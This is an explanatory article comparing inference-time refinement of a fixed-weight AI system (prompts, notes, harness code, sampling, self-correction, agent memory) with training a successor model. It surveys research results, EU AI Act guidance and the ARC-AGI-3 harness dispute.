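# Inference-time refinement and training a successor model: when outside guidance becomes built-in capability

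## What is the difference between refining a deployed system and training a successor?

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or word-fragment (a "token") at a time. Developers train it by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its continuations. When a company builds a product on the model, those numbers normally stay fixed. The product can still improve, because people, and increasingly the AI system itself, can rewrite its instructions, add to its stored notes and change the code around it. The alternative is to train a new model that does the same work without that help. The choice affects cost, control and whether anyone can credit an improvement to the model itself.

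Suppose a software company uses an AI coding assistant to write its billing code. The assistant keeps storing prices as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Over enough invoices, these errors add up and the totals drift. A human reviewer keeps rejecting the code and asking the assistant to store money as a whole number of cents. The assistant fixes the file, but the next morning it makes the same mistake in another one.

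### Four places for the correction

The obvious place to use a reviewer's comment is the current answer. The reviewer types the comment into the conversation, and the assistant rewrites the file. The comment is now part of the model's *context*, which is everything the model receives when the software calls it (instructions, the conversation so far, open files). It stays there until the session ends. The model keeps nothing between calls. A conversation seems continuous only because the surrounding software resends the earlier turns each time.

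Someone could instead add the comment to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or to a file of project notes from which the software picks whatever looks relevant. Every new session then starts with the line about cents already in the context.

A programmer who doesn't trust the model to follow a note might write an automated check that scans each proposed change for prices or totals in floating-point format, blocks any change that contains one, and sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Unlike a note, the check works whether or not the model follows instructions.

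The last option is to change the model. The company collects a few thousand billing tasks that the assistant completed correctly with the note and the check in place, then trains a new model on the results without the note or the check. If the training succeeds, the new model writes whole cents without a reminder.

A model's *weights* are the internal numbers set by training. Strictly speaking, the *model* is the weights plus the fixed recipe for computing with them. The *harness*, sometimes called a "scaffold", is the code around the model that calls it repeatedly, keeps state, supplies tools and selects what goes into the context. *Guidance* is any help from outside the weights, including the reviewer's comment, the note and the check.

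### The system as a pair

Several research groups use nearly the same notation to divide an AI system into parts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents the system as a pair, (M, H). M is the model or models with their weights, and H is the harness, which consists of tools, context, memory, skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) and executable code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division with different letters. *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also makes it, separating the weights from a store of persistent "artifacts" such as tools, code and memories.

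They differ over where to put the conversation in progress. Zhou and colleagues list context among the parts of the harness. Ren and colleagues, in their survey, give the momentary contents of a task a symbol of their own and leave them out of the pair, on the ground that the system typically discards them when the task is over. Their version suits the billing example better, since it separates the comment that vanishes overnight from the note that is still there in the morning. With x for this short-lived state, the four corrections look like this:

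| Where the correction goes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | (M, H), state x | (M, H), state x′ |
| A stored note or system prompt | (M, H) | (M, H′) |
| The harness code | (M, H) | (M, H′) |
| The weights of a new model | (M, H) | (M′, H), or M′ with a smaller harness |

Inference-time refinement covers the top three rows, where answers or stored guidance improve but M does not change. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The bottom row produces a *successor*, a model with new weights trained at least partly on what an earlier system produced with guidance.

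In this kind of training, engineers train a *student* to match the outputs of a *teacher*. The teacher here is the whole pair (M, H), because the good billing code came from the old model with the note in its context and the check on its output. The student is M′, which works without H. A model can be a useful teacher for a copy of itself because M writes better billing code with the note than without it, and the student can acquire that improvement.

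### How the two routes compare

The comment in the conversation is lost when the session ends. The note and the check last as long as the harness loads them, and the change in the weights lasts in every copy of the new model. But the notes and checks can outlast the training when the base model is replaced. When the vendor releases a completely new model next year, the company can attach its old notes and checks to it within an afternoon. Whatever it trained into M′ does not carry over, so it has to repeat the training on the new base.

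The two approaches also differ in cost. The model has to process a note on every call, so even a 25-token note adds 250,000 tokens a day at 10,000 calls. If the harness always includes 300 such notes, the total is 75 million. The check adds a running cost too, because each rejection means another attempt. Training is expensive once, but the result is nearly free to use. If training costs C and saves s on each call, it pays for itself after C/s calls. Lin and colleagues make a related argument that, for recurring failures, learning a solution once and reusing it is better than thinking longer each time. However, they usually prefer to put the lesson in tested harness code, which also removes most of the repeated effort and needs no training run. C is also a one-time cost only if there are no new lessons to train in. A team that learns something new every week has to either keep retraining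 or keep notes in the meantime.

Changes to notes and code are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. Anyone can read the line about cents, see who added it and delete it. Ren and colleagues' survey describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and more reversible than changes to the weights, and Lin and colleagues call weight updates opaque and difficult to govern. A whole training run is easy to undo if somebody kept the old weights, but it is hard to remove one lesson and leave the rest. If the new model handles money well but dates badly, its developers can't fix the problem with dates by deleting a line.

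Lin and colleagues describe a system that computes response times from a company's server logs. It starts to fail when an update to the logging software renames a field and nests some of the data one level deeper. Retraining to fix this small, local mismatch would affect the whole model's behaviour and risk *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of older abilities during new training. They propose that the system instead write a small adapter for the new format, test it and keep it only if the tests pass. The case is imagined, in a paper that argues for their own framework, and they do not measure this approach against retraining. It is still persuasive, largely because the name of a log field is a local fact that will probably change again. The need for exact arithmetic with money applies almost everywhere and will still apply next year, so there is a much better case for training it into the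 weights.

The difference in reach is harder to specify. Suppose the company starts selling in Japan, where the yen has no cents in use, and in Kuwait, where the dinar divides into 1,000 fils. Taken literally, the note about cents is now wrong for both. The check looks for fields called "price" or "total", so it misses one called "refund". A successor might have learned to count in the smallest unit of any currency, in which case it would handle yen and dinars without guidance for either. But it might equally have learned to multiply by 100, and only testing it on such currencies would show which. A capable model with the note about cents in its context may well work out what to do with yen too. A more dependable difference is that a note has an effect only where the harness includes it, while a change in the weights is present at every call, even where it is unwanted. For example, too strong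 a habit of using integers would be a nuisance in a physics simulation, where floating-point numbers are the right choice. Ren and colleagues' survey accordingly describes weight changes as global and scaffold changes as more dependent on context.

Finally, the two differ in how easily others can copy them. Anyone who sees the note, which is a single sentence, can paste it into a rival product built on a different model. Harness code is nearly as easy to copy, though it needs some adaptation. Copying M′ exactly requires the file of weights, which a customer who pays a vendor to fine-tune a model (train it a little further on the customer's own data) often never gets. An outsider with ordinary access can still train a student model on M′'s answers, but the quality of the imitation is uncertain. Access to data can also be an obstacle to training. Lin and colleagues point out that many organisations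 may not pool user feedback or proprietary records for central retraining. A note or a tool on the organisation's own machines lets it improve the system without sending the data anywhere.

### Cases near the line

It can be hard to tell which half of the pair (M, H) has changed, especially in systems with *fast weights*, numbers that work like weights but change while the system is in use. Ren and colleagues' survey traces the idea to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, in which a slowly trained network learned to set the fast weights of another. According to the survey, something similar happens whenever a present-day model processes its context, because the intermediate results it stores act like temporary, context-dependent changes to its weights. Counting those changes as a new model would mean that every conversation produces one.

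*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more serious candidate, TMEM, which actually trains during use. TMEM starts each task with its ordinary weights and works normally until the context reaches a set length, for instance 4,096 tokens. The harness then prompts the model to turn the session so far into question-and-answer pairs, trains it briefly on those pairs, clears the context and lets it carry on. This training leaves the base weights unchanged and updates only small add-ons called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each of which adds the product of two much thinner tables to a large table of weights. TMEM keeps one of the thin tables fixed and starts the other at zero, so the add-on has no effect at first. It attaches the add-ons only to some of the tables in the last four layers of the network.

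No written memory survives when the context is cleared, so the model can retain information from earlier in the session only through the fast weights. On LongMemEval-S, a test of 500 questions about long chat histories, TMEM on the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 41.87 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The same model scored 31.66 when it carried a written summary forward and 28.99 when it looked up stored notes. TMEM did not have this advantage everywhere. With the 4-billion-weight version on LoCoMo, another conversation test, it scored virtually the same as the note-retrieval system, 25.72 against 25.66. Training the fast weights on raw session text instead of question-and-answer pairs lowered the smaller model's LongMemEval-S score from 41.24 to 10.37. TMEM also needed more computer memory than the summary method on that test, 22.9 gigabytes against 12.7, and somewhat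 more time.

Judged by what remains after a task, TMEM has not produced a successor, because the next task begins from the base model with the add-on reset to zero. Judged by where the change happened, it has, because the add-on consists of numbers of the same sort as the weights. The first test is more useful. M stands for what the system carries from one session to the next, so TMEM's fast weights belong with the short-lived state x, along with the comment that the reviewer typed into the conversation. If someone saved the add-on and loaded it the next morning, the combination would be a successor, though a minor one. TMEM's developers also train the base weights between runs, partly so that the model writes better question-and-answer pairs for its own later use, and that is successor training in the ordinary sense.

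Users of a product see neither M nor H, so they can mistake a change in H for a new model. If a vendor edits its hidden system prompt overnight, customers may report that "the model" has changed, although M is the same and only H has become H′. Such a change can still matter a good deal. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI law from a Brussels think tank, describes an HR department that uses the vendor's settings page to adjust its recruitment software's scoring rules and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Only H has changed in the notation used here, but the risks to applicants may shift even though no one has touched code or training data. In another of the paper's cases, the vendor changes M by replacing the underlying model with a newer version inside the same product, and accuracy changes significantly.

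The opposite confusion arises when a developer continues training a model and keeps its name. If the new training data includes work that the earlier version did with guidance, the result is a successor even if the name is the same. A version number or a fingerprint of the weights file identifies the change more reliably than the name does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead count a model from the start of its first large training run and treat everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. The provider therefore doesn't need new paperwork after each round of training, but must keep the existing paperwork up to date.

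A separate test applies when another company modifies the model. The European Commission (2025) regards that company as the provider of a new model, with the documentation and copyright duties that follow, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines do not bind the courts and that each case needs its own assessment, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. The criterion uses compute as a sign of how much a modification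 changes the model. Training on a few thousand corrected billing tasks would use far less than a third of the original compute, however much it changed the assistant's code, and a new harness uses no training compute. The Commission also excludes the compute that went into training a teacher, so a student could gain a great deal from a strong teacher and stay under the threshold. The compute figure also doesn't show whether the modified model can do alone what the original did only with guidance.

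## How far can a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

Extra calls to the same model can improve its results a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another. The gain depends mostly on the source of the information that separates good answers from bad ones. This source may be the model's own judgement, a *verifier* (an automatic check of correctness, such as a unit test or a proof checker) or a person. A system with fixed weights can keep improving as long as the source can still distinguish a better answer from a worse one and the model can produce the better answer.

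### Sampling several answers

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest refinement is to ask several times and keep one answer. If the harness can't check the answers, it can keep the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tried this with an early version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Without being given any new facts, the model got 76.7% right with one answer per problem, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. Voting helps because correct solutions all end at the same number, while mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong answers.

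Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. More votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a verifier can recognise the right answer, the harness needs only one correct sample. When each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 97% for p = 0.3 and ten samples. But a verifier can't select an answer that never appears. If p is one in a million, a thousand samples will include a correct answer only about 0.1% of the time.

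### Criticising and revising

The harness can also prompt the model to improve an answer it has already given, instead of drawing independent ones. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, give specific criticism of it, and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step. The cycle runs up to four times, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the context. In one example, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the criticism is that a formula would be faster, and the revision uses n(n+1)/2.

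In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, with the largest gains on tasks scored by preference. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 in dialogue but only from 92.9 to 93.1 in maths, where GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. Madaan and colleagues traced the weak maths results to the criticism step, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose above five points.

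*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carried the criticism over from one attempt to the next. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness puts the last few reflections (usually one to three) into the context for the next try. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent (a model that acts step by step through a harness) completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. Without reflections, retrying stopped helping after six or seven rounds. In these tasks, a hand-written rule marked an attempt as failed when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the failure signal came from comparing each answer with the answer key. For programming, it came from unit tests that the model wrote itself.

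Huang and colleagues objected to the answer key. If the loop stops as soon as the answer is right, the model never gets a chance to spoil a correct answer, and in real use nobody has the key. They ran the same kind of loop with and without it:

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
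| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-3.5's score collapsed on CommonSenseQA because the test is multiple-choice with plausible wrong options. Asking the model to look for problems nudged it towards another option, whether or not its first answer was right. The format also raises the scores in the right-hand column, because the model can rule out an option each time it is told its answer is wrong.

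Huang and colleagues had two further criticisms of earlier work. The first concerned the number of responses that some methods need. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. The second was that some starting prompts were weak. In a Self-Refine task that asks for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

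They thought the cause was that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) supports this, since models were better at fixing a mistake when someone told them where it was.

Results with newer models are more encouraging. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 without any outside feedback. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average, and Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. On the second pass, the models worked out something that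 was already implicit in the question and their first answer.

The change in accuracy is the share of answers that a revision repairs minus the share that it ruins. On SAT, no model ruined more than 2.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 10.6% and ruined 9.3%, so its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse.

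So the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves no longer holds, but Huang and colleagues' explanation has held up fairly well. Self-correction works best where the model can check the answer. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting on an equal number of calls, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of the money. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models' accuracy eventually falls as self-correction gets longer.

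### Searching with a verifier

With a good enough verifier, a harness can try many candidates and use each failure to guide the next attempt. ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, suits this method. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every puzzle has a different rule. In *ARC Prize 2025*, their technical report on that year's competition, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the *refinement loop* the competition's defining theme.

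Two of the entries show how such a loop works. For each puzzle, the system generates many candidate programs that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. One entry uses programs written in ordinary language, and the other uses Python. The system tests the candidates on the example pairs and uses the results to produce better ones until a program gets every example right. It then applies that program to the new grid. The examples serve as a built-in verifier, but an imperfect one, because a program can fit three examples and still embody the wrong rule.

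Verifiers can also rank candidates wrongly partway through a search. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark paper on reasoning, cites earlier work on mathematical search in which such errors cut off paths that would have led to a solution. When this happens, extra computation helps less than the formula for independent samples predicts.

Poetiq built a refinement harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model whose weights it could not change. The model alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. With the harness, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle. On 100 puzzles, the harness would add 23 solutions for about $3,000, or roughly $130 per additional solution. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the competition, listed Opus 4.5 without the harness at 37.6% and $2.20 per puzzle.

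Chollet and colleagues use "refinement loop" more broadly than "inference-time refinement". The winning competition entry scored 24% at only $0.20 per puzzle, but it briefly trained a model's weights on each puzzle's examples. Poetiq's gain is therefore better evidence of how much a harness can improve a model whose weights stay fixed.

They also name two conditions under which current systems can reliably automate a kind of task. The model's training data must cover the relevant knowledge, and the task must provide feedback that a system can check. These resemble the two limits in the sampling example, where the model must sometimes produce the right answer and the harness must identify it. The first condition is hard to confirm from outside. During ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a grid to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither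 ARC nor colours. This suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material, so some of its success on these supposedly novel puzzles may rest on familiarity. ARC Prize expects vendors to move such loops behind their own APIs (the interfaces customers use to call a model), where customers could no longer distinguish the loop's contribution from the model's.

### When correct feedback isn't enough

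A person can supply information that neither the model nor a test has, including what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On 1,000 naturalistic samples, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%. The comment helped the small model more, but even with it, the model failed to resolve nearly half the complaints.

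*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) studied this kind of failure under conditions that few real users could match. When a "solver" model answered a question wrongly, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote targeted feedback that explained the mistake without revealing the final answer. To write it, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking.

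Better feedback helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, which was 26.7 points more than when the feedback only marked its answers wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the gap was 3 to 8 points. A solver can find the right option on GPQA by elimination alone, so the AIME gap is more informative.

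Poor feedback explains only a minority of the remaining errors. Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors on questions that the two Claude solvers never got right, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample. Depending on the solver and the test, it classified 62.8% to 100% of the errors as failures by the solver to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figure for AIME rests on very few cases, since the test has only 30 problems.

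The researchers then forced more variety by drawing 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried. Scores rose but still fell short, and the researchers could not explain why. They found no link between the shortfall and the solver's confidence or how familiar the subject was, and different models got stuck on different questions. The solvers are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, the experiment shows that a correct verdict with a good explanation doesn't guarantee a correct revision. This is a third limit, beyond the two that Chollet and colleagues name.

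### Notes that accumulate across tasks

The billing assistant's note about whole cents came from a human reviewer. Many recent agents write their own notes instead. After each task, the harness prompts the model for lessons and stores the reply for later tasks. A verifier may correctly report that the agent failed, but the model has to infer why, and the harness may store a wrong explanation as a lesson.

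In August 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues re-tested two such systems in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Both ran on GPT-5-mini and received the true result of every task. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the agent completed 54.8% of tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

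Even that small gain depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena's standard order starts with easier tasks, so the agent's early notes come mostly from work it got right. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank did 4.5 points worse than the agent with no memory. Adding memory also increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks and two memory systems. On tasks in the code-hosting service GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

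A lucky result early in a run can affect an agent's later behavior through its stored notes. When the map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. The estimate occasionally passed by chance, so the formula went into memory as a useful lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the formula later, even though the site had a route planner. Other notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use.

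Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing step additional information: the scoring rules, error messages from the website and a clearer description of what the agent could do. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below that of the agent with no notes. They calculated that the additions recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

An agent in a real job also has to keep old lessons while it learns new ones. In October 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* with Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose weights stayed frozen. The agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, each block from one group (database queries, tool use or simulated science experiments). Its only feedback was whether it had succeeded, and nobody told it when the group changed. After each block, the researchers tested the current harness on separate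 tasks from every group, including groups the agent had already finished and groups it had not yet reached. They ran four sequences with three methods. The table shows the averages in percentage points, relative to the starting harness except in the column for losses.

| Method | What it changes | Gain on a group just after practising it | Loss from practising other groups | Net gain at the end |
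|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A store of notes | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | A section of the system prompt | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, notes, skills and code | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

All three methods improved the agent on average, but GEPA, which learned the most from each block, also lost the most. It rewrites one passage that the model sees on every task, so a rule for database queries also appears in unrelated tasks. It also condenses old rules to make room for new ones. In one sequence, it cut 3,386 characters of database advice to 1,034 when the tasks changed, and by the end it had lost its four-point gain on one of the databases. Meta-Harness kept an edit only if it improved accuracy on the current tasks. This rule rejected at least half the proposed edits in two of the sequences, which protected old skills but also limited new learning.

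The most damaging case involved two groups of tasks with the same tools and almost identical wording. In the first, the user's request left out necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them. In the second, the request was complete and questions counted against the agent. Practice on the first group raised GEPA's accuracy on those tasks by 15.5 points. After practice on the second, only 2.5 points of that gain remained, because GEPA had replaced the advice to ask with advice to act at once.

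ReasoningBank kept both lessons in its store and still lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the first group. It retrieves notes by how similar the requests are, and these requests were as similar across the two groups as within them. By the end, for 52% of the tasks that called for a question, it retrieved a note from the group where asking was wrong. A stricter similarity threshold would not have separated the two groups. The harness would need to select notes by what the task requires, in this case by whether the user has left anything out.

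## If a better harness raises the score, has the model become more capable?

A new harness can raise a model's score without changing its weights. The higher score may still be the more accurate one, because the old harness may have prevented the model from doing something it could already do. How to interpret such a gain became a practical question in September 2026 for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

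ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, which also made the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on which refinement loops did so well. It is a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. About 500 members of the public played them before the launch, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. An AI that needs more actions than that scores lower.

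Some of the games are public, but official scores come from a Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize uses only with vendors that agree not to keep the data. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores on that set of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

### What each harness keeps between calls

A game can take hundreds of moves and many calls to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use its earlier thinking only if the harness sends that thinking back.

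ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every vendor's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes, which the harness returns for the rest of the game. The harness doesn't return the model's private reasoning, the working text that many current models generate before their visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses the vendor's own context features. For Astra, it carries the private reasoning from one call to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary (*compaction*).

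ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does before it answers. These are the scores on the Semi-Private set, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
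| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At high effort, the adapter raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both, including public games, and found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Over all the games, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster. A likely reason is that a model with its earlier reasoning in the context doesn't have to work out the rules again at every move.

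With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it managed at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The adapter raised the score at this setting by 61.5 points. If the setting does what its name suggests, there was little or no private reasoning to carry over, so most of the gain must have come from something else the adapter keeps, perhaps a fuller record of the game. This remains a guess because ARC Prize published no runs with only one of the two features switched on.

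ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the differences within the adapter column may be chance. The Standard column varies far more, and its odd dip at low effort might not appear in a second run.

Astra's 62.7% also depended on how well it took notes. It recorded rules, positions and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to two of the game's mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar but less precise notes. A model that plays well but writes poor notes would do badly with the Standard harness, because it would lose whatever it didn't write down.

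### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had criticised the official harness five weeks before it released Astra. The company was puzzled that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%, because Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and, by OpenAI's account, solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of Sol's early moves.

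OpenAI then ran the public games with a harness that retained the reasoning and used compaction. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but says the two are almost equal because most of the text is game grids. Both of Sol's scores are for the public set, so neither is comparable with the official 7.8%.

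OpenAI has a strong case that the official harness understated what Sol could do. The company trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about the games. Without them, Sol was like a chess player who has a list of past moves and a few brief notes but can't remember the reasons for the moves. The people who took the test kept their memories between moves, and ARC Prize's own policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as exactly as it can.

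ARC Prize's case starts with the need to compare models. If each vendor uses its own context features, a gap between two scores may come from the models or from the quality of the summaries, and outsiders can't check which because they can't read the retained reasoning. When every model uses the same interface, the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% within a few months is easy to interpret. ARC Prize also points out that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs. It thinks this should be enough for a future system with general intelligence, which could learn any skill as efficiently as a person. Astra's result gives this view some support. Astra reached 62.7% under the limits that OpenAI blamed for Sol's 7.8%, so those limits were only part of Sol's problem.

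According to the technology news site The Decoder, the two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked some features.

Testing two models through the same interface may still be unfair, because a model that learned in training to rely on its retained reasoning will lose more without it than one that learned to write everything down. Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue more generally in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the same conditions can hold different models back by different amounts, and conclude that a fair comparison may need different conditions for each model. Since September, ARC Prize has reported labeled results from both harnesses.

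### Supplying a method or keeping the model's own work

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had coded in their own strategy for the known game, and it didn't transfer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly unverified results, includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness." It scored 95.3% on the public games.

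By contrast, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the Provider Adapter gives Astra only what Astra observed or wrote earlier in the same game. In the billing example, the reviewer's note about whole cents adds a requirement from outside. If the harness merely stopped deleting a file that the assistant had opened ten minutes earlier, the assistant would only keep information it already had.

A practical way to tell these kinds of help apart is to run the harness on tasks its builders have never seen. The Opus harness failed that test. The adapter passed it, scoring at least 96.7% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Noqta, another technology site, reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet favors a similar rule, which would prohibit harnesses made specially for the benchmark and permit general settings that every API customer can use.

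Many harnesses fall somewhere in between. PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox in which to run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, added a second one for combat and a third for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Astra devised this method itself. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no way to run code. The leaderboard entry DreamTeam supplies more of the method. It divides the work among six fixed roles, which together build and revise an executable model of the game. People designed this way of working but didn't supply the rules of any particular game. DreamTeam scored 38.1% on the public set.

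Adding features to a harness doesn't guarantee a better score, either. ARC Prize adapted the agent harness OpenClaw for the games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored only 5.2% on the public set.

Even the adapter does more than store information. Compaction has to leave things out, and OpenAI designed the compaction procedure. A good summary of 200 moves may be more useful than the full list of moves, and OpenAI's engineers may deserve some of the credit for that summary.

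### Whose capability is it?

One answer is that a capability belongs to the weights alone. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat everything else, including the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and the surrounding code, as *background conditions*. They compare these to the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in dim light, although they'll make more mistakes.

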